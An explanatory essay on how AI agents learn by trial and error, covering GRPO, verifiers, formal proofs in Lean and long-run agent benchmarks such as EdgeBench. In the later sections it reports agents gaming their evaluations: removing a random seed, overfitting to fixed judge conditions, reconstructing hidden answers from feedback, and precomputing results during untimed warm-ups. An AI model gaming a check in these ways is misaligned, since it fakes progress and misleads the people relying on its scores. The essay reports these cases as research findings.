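# Limits of learning from trial-and-error feedback for AI agents in open-ended real-world tasks

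## How an AI agent learns from trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things, receiving a score, and doing more of what scored well. For decades researchers applied it mainly to games, robots and simulations. AI companies now also use it to train agents, which are AI models that take a series of actions with tools, see the results, and continue until they have finished a job. These agents write software, search archives, fill in forms and run experiments.

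Trial-and-error learning works very well when someone can check the results quickly and easily. A game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and a computer can play millions of them. Results are harder to check in much of the work that people would like to give agents. A business plan may take years to succeed or fail, and it may fail for reasons unrelated to the plan. The right answer to a customer may depend on facts that the agent cannot see. Offices rely on unwritten habits, and people disagree about what a fair settlement is. It is still unclear how far trial and error can take agents in such work, and much depends on how the learning happens.

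### One bug, several attempts

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a developer wants an agent that can fix bugs like this. The agent receives the bug report, a copy of the shop's code and a set of automated tests, one of which fails because of the double charge. It can open files, change them and run programs. A typical attempt takes dozens of actions. The agent searches for the payment code, reads a few files, edits one, runs the tests, sees a new failure, edits again and declares the bug fixed. One complete attempt is called an episode.

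At each point in the episode, a language model chooses the next action. The rule it uses to choose is called the policy. The policy is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and it gives each possible action a probability based on everything the agent has seen so far. For example, there might be a 40% chance that the agent runs the failing test next and a 5% chance that it opens the shipping code. The same agent can therefore approach the same bug differently each time, reproducing the double charge before it changes anything on one attempt and editing the first suspicious line on another. Trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know is called exploration, and training needs it to have different attempts to compare.

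When the agent stops, a program runs the tests and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail. This number is the reward, which training tries to increase. Here the reward is outcome feedback, meaning it comes only at the end and doesn't rate individual edits. The copied code, the tools and the tests make up the training environment. After each episode, the developer's software resets the environment by restoring the broken code, so the next attempt starts clean.

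### From a score to a change in the weights

Training has to turn these ones and zeros into adjustments to billions of weights. The standard tool is the policy gradient. For every action in an episode, the training program works out which small change in the weights would have made that action more likely. If the episode went better than expected, it moves the weights in that direction. If the episode went worse, it moves them the opposite way. As a formula:

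Δθ = α · A · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ is the weights and Δθ is the change in them. πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and ∇θ log πθ(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability fastest. The small number α sets the size of the step. The advantage A is how much better or worse the episode turned out than expected. The program adds up these changes over all the actions in many episodes.

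The policy gradient uses only a score, so an agent can learn without the examples of correct answers that imitation requires. The agent can therefore in principle find solutions that no person has shown it, but what it learns depends heavily on the score.

To judge whether an attempt went better than expected, the program needs an estimate of the expected reward. Older methods trained a second neural network to supply one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the rest of the group. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls GRPO the "workhorse" of training language models to reason, and DeepSeek used it for its model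 R1, according to *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025).

Suppose the agent tries to fix the double charge eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The squared distances from that mean add up to 1.5. Dividing by eight gives 0.1875, and the square root of that, 0.433, is the standard deviation. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses this version of the formula, which divides by the number of attempts. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Rarer results get advantages further from zero. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65. If seven had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of +0.38, and the one failure −2.65.

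As a toy example of how this changes behaviour, suppose the policy has a 37.5% chance of starting by reproducing the double charge, and three of the eight attempts start that way, including both successes. If a single weight controls the choice through a logistic curve, one update with a step size of 1, averaged over the eight attempts, raises the chance to about 46%. The one failure that also started by reproducing the bug lowers the figure slightly, but the two successes outweigh it. In a real episode, everything else the agent did on the way to a success also becomes more likely, including a pointless detour through the shipping code. Training relies on many episodes to average out such accidents.

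In practice, training also discourages large changes to the model. Under GRPO, once an action's probability has shifted by a set amount in one round of updates, shifting it further no longer improves the training objective. GRPO can also penalize the model for drifting away from a fixed reference model, though many developers leave this penalty out.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. *RePO* (2025) describes this as a particular problem for tasks that are much too easy or much too hard, and for policies whose attempts have grown too alike. An agent that fixes a given bug one time in four will fail all eight attempts in about 10% of groups. For an agent that succeeds one time in a hundred, the figure is 92%. In the training runs for *Rewarding the Unlikely*, the researchers set aside attempts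 with zero advantage and updated the model only after collecting enough of the others. This makes each update more useful, but the agent still learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

Developers therefore start from a model that has already learned much by imitating human text. In a 2025 interview with Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that imitation gives a model its first right answers to learn from, but Sutton disagreed.

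### Lessons in the weights and lessons in the notes

The agent can also improve without any change to its weights. Suppose its first repair fails, and the error message shows that the payment service resends a request whenever the connection is slow. The agent records this in a notes file and tries a different repair. The model now has this information in the text it reads before choosing its next action. Improvement during one job through notes, files and context is called in-run learning. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, count both routes as learning by trial and error, since the agent adapts its behaviour to its experience either way.

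A change to the agent's weights lasts and affects every copy of the agent and every task it does, but it takes many episodes and nobody can read it. A line in a notes file takes effect after a single failure, and a person can inspect or delete it, but it helps only while the agent has the file and pays attention to it. In-run learning can bring large gains where the agent can test its own work as it goes.

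### Where the score comes from

In the example, the score comes from a verifier, a program or procedure that decides whether a result is correct. Test suites and the proof checkers that mathematicians use are both verifiers. A good verifier is fast, uses very few resources, and gives the same answer every time, which makes it practical to run thousands of episodes. But it checks only what its author thought to check, so if no test covers refunds, a repair that breaks refunds still earns a 1.

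The shop could instead measure the real-world result by releasing the repair and counting double charges over the following month. That count is closer to what the owner cares about, but it takes a month to collect and other things affect it. For example, a busy holiday week will produce more double charges than a quiet one, whatever the agent did.

People's reactions are also feedback. An engineer may reject the repair because it makes the code hard to maintain, which no test would catch, or a customer may complain. These reactions provide information that is hard to get any other way, but they are scarce and expensive, and people disagree with each other and overlook things.

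Finally, a second AI model can act as judge by reading the repair and grading it, often against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for work that has no single right answer. Such a judge can score thousands of essays or legal memos a day. But its mistakes become part of the reward, so training will push the agent towards whatever the judge overrates.

### The case for learning from experience

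Silver and Sutton argue in their essay that most of AI's learning should move from human examples to trial and error. David Silver had led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, and Sutton co-wrote the field's standard textbook. They argue that a model that imitates people can become competent at what people already do, but human data doesn't contain new theorems or new materials, and the data good enough to improve a strong model is running out. Experience doesn't have this limit, in their view, because an agent generates better data as it improves. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people, produced a hundred million more using feedback from a proof checker, and went on to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

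Silver and Sutton apply the same reasoning to rewards. An expert who rates an agent's proposal is prejudging it, because the expert has not seen what it leads to. An agent that trains on such ratings cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards instead, which come from the consequences of an action. People can still supply these, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tasted rather than rating the recipe on paper. The essay lists dozens of other possible signals, including exam results, heart rate, error rates, energy use, profit and "likes".

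An agent that single-mindedly pursued a signal from that list, such as profit or likes, would be dangerous, so Silver and Sutton propose letting users guide which signals count. A separate neural network would compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. If a user asked to get fitter, the network might base the reward on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user later said they felt worse, the network would adjust how it calculates the reward. The agent would thus learn mostly from plentiful measurements, with a small amount of human feedback guiding which ones are used. Silver and Sutton expect this to catch many badly chosen rewards before they do great harm, but they concede that it guarantees nothing.

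AlphaProof and the game-playing programs show that a system can use experience to surpass its human examples, but all of them had a perfect verifier. The evidence is much weaker for the health coach, the language tutor and the user-guided reward, which are proposals that Silver and Sutton's essay does not test. Silver and Sutton say that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards. They think that flexibly combining many measurements will make this possible. That depends on users noticing in time when the combination is wrong. A user can tell that a cake is dry, but may not find out for a year that a fitness plan is slowly damaging a knee.

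### What Sutton added in 2026

In July 2026 Sutton started a company, Oak Lab, based on this argument. He left Keen, the AI company of the programmer John Carmack, to do so (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Oak Lab aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power.

According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton describes discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, which means producing many options, testing them and keeping what works. In his view, an ordinary generative model can produce variation but can't tell which of its novel outputs are good, so the good ones get lost. He exempts systems that add some form of evaluation, and names AlphaProof and the coding agent Claude Code among those capable of true discovery. The agent in the bug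 example would be exempt too. Sutton objects to the lack of evaluation, and a language model can be part of a system that has it.

Sutton also argues that an agent needs to keep learning after its release. He and his co-founder Khurram Javed hold what they call the big world hypothesis: the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents with equally complex minds. Any policy is therefore a rough approximation and has to keep adjusting to the part of the world the agent is in. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton objected that when today's language models are in use, "the weights never change".

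Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that self-driving car companies had trained largely in simulation and done well. Javed replied that engineers had to build the simulator, notice where it departed from real roads, and repair it repeatedly. On this account, the engineers were the ones learning from the world. This is a good reply, though it also shows that simulation works where a task is worth that much labour. Huang also pointed out that assistants already store memories about their users. Javed agreed that context is useful but maintained that the weights must change too. Huang then raised the autocomplete model in the code editor Cursor as an exception to Sutton's complaint. Javed agreed that its weights do change, but explained that, as far as he understood, Cursor's makers collect data from many users and update the model in batches. The model learns from each batch what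 thousands of users have in common, which does little for one user who wants to teach it something specific.

Nobody has yet shown that continual learning works at scale. A network that updates on one new example at a time tends to damage what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks this can be fixed by giving each weight its own step size and steadily supplying the network with fresh random units. But in a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he acknowledged that the field lacks reliable continual learning and gave this as the main reason he could not show large examples of his own design (*Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, The Tech, 2026). The big world hypothesis plausibly explains why a fixed policy will fall short in open-ended work, but not where an agent doing that work would get a trustworthy score.

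### Six conditions for learning from feedback

The mechanism itself shows what has to be in place for trial and error to teach an agent something useful.

1. The right behaviour gets tried. An update can only strengthen what the agent did. If no attempt ever looks at how the payment service repeats its requests, training will not teach the agent to look there.
2. The outcome gets a score, and gets it soon enough and often enough to learn from.
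3. Credit reaches the actions responsible. The policy gradient spreads one advantage over a whole episode, useful steps and useless ones alike. Working out which of them caused the result is the problem of credit assignment, and it grows with the length of the job.
4. The score measures what people want. An agent that deletes the failing test may earn the same 1 as an agent that fixes the bug. Raising the reward in a way that defeats its purpose is reward hacking.
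5. The lesson carries over to real use. The agent practised on a tidy copy of the code with a clear bug report. The live shop has neither.
6. Errors are affordable. Six of the eight attempts in the example failed, and in a training environment that cost some computing time. On the live site each failure could have charged real customers twice.

These conditions are matters of degree, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of another. For example, with enough episodes, errors in assigning credit average out. The exception is a score that measures the wrong thing. More practice makes that problem worse, because the agent gets better at the wrong thing. Learning within a run depends on the same conditions, but the agent must also see its outcomes before the job ends.

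Kahneman and Klein (2009) came to a similar view of human learning in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, which asks when a professional's intuition deserves trust. To their surprise, they largely agreed, though Kahneman had studied error and bias and Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgements were often right. For intuition to be trustworthy, the environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had a real chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide, since people who lack the skill can feel just as sure.

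A review by the psychologist James Shanteau found real expertise among test pilots, chess masters and livestock judges, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and college admissions officers. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be expert with accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, an agent's record of passing tests is weak evidence that it can judge whether a feature is worth building.

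A score can mislead the learner. An early twentieth-century physician believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he did not wash his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease, so practice and clear feedback made him worse.

The comparison with people is imperfect, partly because machines have some advantages. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgement with simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. A formula can find weak cues in a large number of cases and apply them the same way every time, which people find hard. An agent that practises across thousands of episodes might also learn from feedback too noisy to teach a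 person anything. But Kahneman and Klein say such formulas need many similar cases, a reliable and measurable criterion of success, and little chance that conditions will change.

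## Tasks whose results can be checked

Trial and error has achieved the most in tasks whose results are easy to check. A good check is quick and repeatable and uses few resources. It is also correct, meaning that it passes results that meet the goal and fails those that don't.

The tests for the double-charging bug are quick and repeatable and take few resources to run, but they aren't fully correct. A month's count of real double charges is closer to correct, but it is slow and noisy. Much real work requires a similar trade-off, though it is largely absent from games and formal proofs, and sometimes from code.

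### Games, proofs and code

Games have all four properties, because the rules determine who wins. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, by playing against itself, without studying human games. It played about 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. After about four hours, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program of the time.

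Mathematicians can get a similar check by writing out every step of a proof in a programming language called a proof assistant. A small program called the kernel then confirms that each step follows from the ones before. The best-known proof assistant is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). DeepMind's AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's main example, used Lean to check its proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. It had up to three days per problem, during which it generated easier and related versions and trained on them. But people had first translated the problems into Lean by hand.

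DeepSeek-R1 (2025) brought the same approach to a general language model. The Chinese company DeepSeek computed rewards with simple programs that compared a final answer with the known one or ran code against tests. An early version, trained without worked examples of reasoning, improved from solving about 16% of problems on the first try in an American high-school competition to solving over 70%. DeepSeek chose not to judge these tasks with a neural network because the model might learn to exploit it. Comparing final answers is still a weaker check than a proof kernel, since a model that reaches the right number by bad reasoning earns full reward.

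### The mathematics of 2026

In February 2026 mathematicians set AI a test called First Proof, made up of ten research problems. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* were arguments in ordinary mathematical prose, which specialists had to read. After their feedback, OpenAI thought at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Another that it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, and several were still under review.

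By August, OpenAI was adding formal checks. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents new results on problems in fields from geometry to cryptography. The text the model generated to find all the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's prices. The model then translated each argument into Lean.

On September 8 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that speeds can become infinite under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished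 work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work, and a formal check of the proof can't settle who should get credit.

The largest release came on October 6, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published something on about 9% of them. A success rate this low would be unacceptable for an employee, but it is acceptable in mathematics as long as someone can tell the successes from the failures, because a failed attempt uses only some computing time and a correct proof is permanent.

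About 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew the next day had none. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements, and the mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expects more errors to turn up. Three withdrawals caused by one error are too few to estimate an error rate for the unchecked papers, but Lean's kernel would have rejected an argument that depended on a wrong sign.

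### What a proof checker settles

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended theorem. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero. Setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0.

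This mistake would be noticed, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof. Of the 290 results in the October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper.

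Checking the statement can be hard. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. To understand what Axiom's system proved, a reader needs to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, many from an AI-written library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written formalizations, warns that people still need to verify that the formal statements match the original papers.

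The same gap appears outside mathematics. A reader commenting on the blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) points out that a formal check can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what the owner needed. For security rules or automated contracts, the commenter argues, most of the difficult human work is writing the right specification. Making proofs easier to produce helps somewhat, since people can revise the specification and check again.

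The time and computing power needed to check a proof also vary widely. The link blog skybrian-links.exe.xyz quotes a mathematician who refused to read a 12-page AI-written argument and asked for a Lean version instead. The Lean version arrived four hours later and was 1,076 lines long. The mathematician confirmed both the statement and the proof in less than five minutes on a laptop. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. Xena describes an attempt to check it that ran out of memory, and the check needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Keeping checks repeatable also took work, because definitions and theorems written for one early version of Lean could break in the next.

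A model can now produce and check proofs faster than people can decide whether the definitions are sound. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the new abilities but worry that a rush to formalize everything could do lasting damage.

### When each trial takes a laboratory

Laboratory experiments provide another good way to check results. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses the molecular machinery of cells outside living cells. GPT-5 proposed a batch of chemical mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the measurements to plan the next batch. Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of making the protein fell by 40% compared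 with the best earlier method.

Measuring the protein is close to measuring what the researchers wanted, so the check is about as accurate as it could be. But every trial uses up chemicals and robot time, and the reactions take hours. The laboratory made up for this by testing thousands of mixtures at once, which gave the model plenty of data. Still, with six rounds, the model had only five chances to change its plan in response to results. A software agent can change its plan that often in a few minutes.

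Learning from trial and error suits problems where many small experiments can run in parallel and each gives a clear numerical result. It would work much less well for a drug trial that lasts years or a factory that a company can build only once.

### Learning during a twelve-hour job

*EdgeBench*, published in July 2026 by Zhu, Zhou and colleagues at the Chinese company ByteDance, tests how agents improve while they work. It has 134 tasks, and agents get at least 12 hours for each. The model's weights stay fixed, so any improvement comes from learning during the run. Human experts would need an average of 57 hours per task and up to 320 for the longest.

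The tasks include 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in optimization, 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 in games. In one, the agent must reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Others require large changes to real software, or documents that would take a professional about three days to produce.

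Each task has two feedback loops. In the inner loop, the agent works on its own copy of the materials, where it can run tests or simulations and see errors immediately. In the outer loop, it submits its work to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests or applies private grading criteria and returns a score, a verdict or a diagnosis. The agent cannot open the judge's files, and it often has to wait between submissions. The researchers compare this to real work, where an engineer tests a design privately before showing it to a client. The evaluation software also scores the work at regular intervals, without showing the agent the results, so the researchers can track progress between submissions.

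They ran five models three times on each task. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

| Model | After 2 hours | After 4 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 31.0 |

All five kept improving, but each reached roughly 70% or more of its 12-hour score in the first two hours. Newer models have since overtaken all of them, so how quickly they improved is now more interesting than their scores.

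### The shape of the learning curve

Zhu and colleagues describe the average progress with a formula:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

Here t is the time the agent has spent, and S(t) is its best score so far. Smax is the ceiling the curve approaches, tmid is the time it takes to reach half that ceiling, and β sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose the ceiling is 60, the halfway time is one hour and β is 0.7. After one hour the score is 60/(1 + 1), or 30. After two hours, (1/2)^0.7 is about 0.62, so the score is 60/1.62, or 37. The score is about 44 after four hours and 51 after twelve, and another twelve hours would add only 3 points. The ratio of points gained to points left to gain is 1 after one hour (30 to 30), and each doubling of the time multiplies that ratio by 2^0.7, or about 1.6.

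To explain this shape, the researchers model a task as a network of small pieces, each worth some points, where finishing one piece makes others easier. For example, a working program makes later debugging possible, and a proved lemma helps with the next proof. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains. If x is the share of the attainable points that the agent has gained, the rate of progress is proportional to x(1 − x), which is largest at the halfway point. The researchers also assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed. Progress therefore depends on the logarithm of time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from six to twelve.

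The formula fits the averages extremely well, with an R² of at least 0.997 for every model (1 is a perfect fit), but a smooth curve that can only rise is easy to fit. Three other S-shaped curves did almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for this formula. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the closest candidates cannot be distinguished with these data, and they prefer their formula because it matches their explanation.

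They also fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and used it to predict the rest, with a typical error below one point. But the models' average scores rose by only 2 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12, so there was little left to predict. The fits to longer runs are more informative, though they cover fewer models, and the same shape held for 28 hours on 80 tasks and for 72 hours on 18 tasks.

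### Continuous work against fresh starts

A rising best score does not prove that an agent is learning, because more attempts give it more chances to score well by luck. If each attempt got a random score from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, the best score would average 50 after one attempt and 86 after six.

*EdgeBench* had Claude Opus 4.8 work on 17 tasks either continuously for 12 hours or in six separate two-hour attempts, starting from nothing each time and keeping only the best result. Continuous work scored 43.0 and separate attempts scored 36.1, so the agent did benefit from what it had accumulated. However, each fresh start took away the half-finished work as well as the lessons, so the difference doesn't show how much the lessons alone helped.

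In another test, the researchers compared versions of Opus 4.8 with context windows of 200,000 and one million tokens (short pieces of text) on 42 tasks. Both versions could keep notes in files, but the one with the larger context was 5.8 points ahead after two hours and 4.4 points ahead after twelve. Keeping notes evidently did not fully replace having the history in context.

The paper claims that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. It measured how much each model improved in two hours on 18 tasks, chosen because different models' first attempts scored about the same. The gain grew roughly eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, and GPT-5.5. A larger share of newer models' submissions improved on their previous best, so the gain did not come only from submitting more often.

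This is good evidence that newer models make better use of feedback on these tasks, but weaker evidence for a general law of learning speed. Two models can start with the same score even if one knows far more about the subject, and that one will probably benefit more from the same error message. The trend also covers less than a year and only the first two hours of work. It is different from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks an agent can finish.

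In a single 12-hour run on the gravitational-wave task, a GPT-5.5 agent raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0, though only 27 of its 224 submissions improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. The agent spent its first 11 submissions getting a reliable pipeline working. It then broke signal matching into smaller problems, such as aligning the two detectors, and made seven useful improvements in 40 submissions. The largest jump came between hours four and five. The judge scored each part of the analysis separately, and the scores showed that the agent's estimates of the black holes' speed and separation were the main weakness. The agent concentrated on those estimates and raised the score for that part from 64 to 89 in 17 submissions.

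The judge's detailed scores contributed much to this result because the agent could use them to locate the problem, which it could not have done with a single overall score.

### What EdgeBench supports

Zhu and colleagues selected tasks that leave room for improvement and give informative feedback. They built such feedback into the professional tasks too, using detailed grading criteria and several rounds of comments that imitate a client's reviews. This makes sense for a study of learning, but the results describe what agents can do when someone has already arranged good feedback, whereas a real client may give one vague comment after a week. The researchers also left out tasks that depend mainly on vision, such as operating software through its screens.

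Scoring an agent by its best result so far also favors the agent, because the score cannot fall even if the agent spoils its own work. A company using the agent would get the same benefit only if it had a way to pick out the best version. During the development of EdgeBench, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack exploited this scoring method by removing a fixed random seed, which made its results more variable and a lucky game more likely. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484.

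In a walking simulation, the judge always used the same starting conditions, so the agent could tune its controller to them. One controller scored 301.5 on the judge's test but averaged about 12 across a hundred other trials. The researchers then switched to several hidden starting conditions. Repeatable scores help an agent learn, but the judge also has to test enough different cases.

Detailed feedback can also reveal the answers, so a judge cannot simply give agents as much information as possible. In a task on predicting fluid flow around a cylinder, the judge reported the error for each case. One agent treated these errors as equations and worked out the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions. Its table of answers scored a perfect 1.000, while the best solution that modelled the physics scored 0.165. The researchers found these problems during development and revised or removed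 the tasks, so the problems did not affect the published scores.

The smooth curve appears only in averages over many tasks. On individual tasks, the agents improved steadily, stalled for hours, jumped suddenly or made their work worse. This is consistent with the theory, in which a task with a few large pieces progresses in jumps. A company could use the curve to estimate the average progress of a large batch of varied jobs, but it is little help in predicting whether a particular job will be finished by the evening.

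### How agents use feedback and experience

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) looked more closely at what happens during such runs. The study gave seven models 36 tasks in AI research and engineering, such as making a program faster or improving a trained model. Each model had three tries of 2 to 12 hours at every task, and model use cost about $100,000 in total. An automatic verifier scored the results from 0 to 1, based on the starting version and an expert's solution.

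The models differed much more in their average results than in their best ones. The gap between the strongest and weakest was 0.237 on the average of three tries, but only 0.122 on the best of three. Weaker models could often find a competitive solution, but less reliably. A user who can check the results can run a weaker model several times and keep the best result, whereas a user who can't check them gets something closer to the average.

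Agents also lost some of what they had gained. Claude Opus 4.7 finished with 98% of its best score during a run, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept only 80%. *EdgeBench*'s scoring method would not show this loss. The researchers also measured how fully and quickly each agent recovered after a change that made its work worse. Opus 4.7 scored 71% on this measure and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32%, though Gemini made few changes and so had few setbacks to recover from.

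Li and colleagues had another AI model revise the instructions and software around LongCat-2.0, one of the weaker models. The new version included reminders to find out what the verifier rewarded, to try a bigger change when progress stalled, and to restore the best version before finishing. LongCat's average rose by 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop these changes and by 0.06 on similar tasks, but did not clearly improve on unrelated ones.

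Li and colleagues also separated the effect of lessons an agent had learned from the effect of its half-finished work, which EdgeBench's comparison of continuous work and fresh starts could not do. They stopped each agent about halfway through a run and made two copies, both with the current solution. One copy continued normally, while the other lost its memory of the run, its notes and the comments in its code. They then compared the next version each copy saved, before the second copy had time to relearn what it had lost.

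Six of the seven models did better with their experience intact. LongCat-2.0 gained the most, at 0.145, while Opus 4.7 gained only 0.036, perhaps because it could find a good next step without much help from its history. Kimi K2.7 Code did slightly worse on average, although its experience helped on 17 tasks and hurt on 10. Experience usually helped agents avoid dead ends and reuse settings that had worked, but it sometimes led them to stick with a wrong early conclusion.

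Lessons carried over less reliably to new tasks. Each model wrote down what it had learned from one of its successful runs, then used these lessons on other tasks of the same general kind. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved by 0.093 on average. Its lessons were mainly about checking requirements and undoing bad changes, and its runs that scored zero fell from 13 out of 57 to none. GPT-5.5 improved by 0.063, Opus 4.7 hardly changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got slightly worse.

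The failures came from applying a lesson in the wrong place. Opus 4.7 had learned to reuse the results of earlier calculations, and it spent six rounds trying this on a task where almost every calculation was new. Worse, on a task that asked it to speed up a standard cryptographic calculation, Gemini learned to compute the answer during the untimed warm-up and return it once timing began. Its best score rose by 0.62, but the calculation was no faster.

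In the three models tested this way, written lessons worked better than access to all the files from the earlier task. Lessons also worked better for the model that wrote them than for another model. GLM-5.2 improved with its own lessons but not with LongCat's, and GLM's lessons did not help LongCat either. If a company changes models, its agents' accumulated notes may therefore become much less useful.

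Li and colleagues then examined the best solution from each model on each task, 252 in total, for new ideas. The largest group, 111 solutions, combined several established techniques. Only three used an approach they considered new, while 16 exploited a weakness in the evaluation. These counts are somewhat unfair to the agents, because an AI model sorted the solutions and people reviewed only those it labelled as new. The verifier also did not score originality, so an agent that found a well-known method with a high score had no reason to look for another.

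## What one score can teach about a long task

The agent in the gravitational-wave task improved quickly because its judge scored each part of the analysis separately. Agents in training often get much less detailed feedback. An agent may take two hundred actions and receive a single score of 1 or 0 at the end, as in the double-charging example.

Learning from a single score makes both exploration and credit assignment difficult, and *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) treats these as separate limitations of current training. Exploration is difficult because the agent has to reach a first success by chance before it can learn to succeed. An agent that never fixes the double charge has no success to learn from. Credit assignment is difficult because the score doesn't show which actions produced a success, so even an agent that fixes the charge half the time may go on reading irrelevant files.

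### How often the scores carry a signal

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same score. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts is mixed, with at least one success and one failure, is

P = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here pⁿ is the chance that every attempt succeeds, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails. With eight attempts, P is 99% when p is 0.5 but only 8% when p is 0.01 or 0.99. A task the agent has nearly mastered is therefore as uninformative as one it nearly always fails, so turning a good agent into an extremely reliable one is slow.

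Information theory offers another way to measure this. The entropy of a score is the average amount of information it provides:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A score provides 1 bit on average when the probability of success, p, is 0.5, and about 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. When p is 0.01, a success provides 6.6 bits, but about 99 of every 100 scores are failures, which provide very little information because they were expected.

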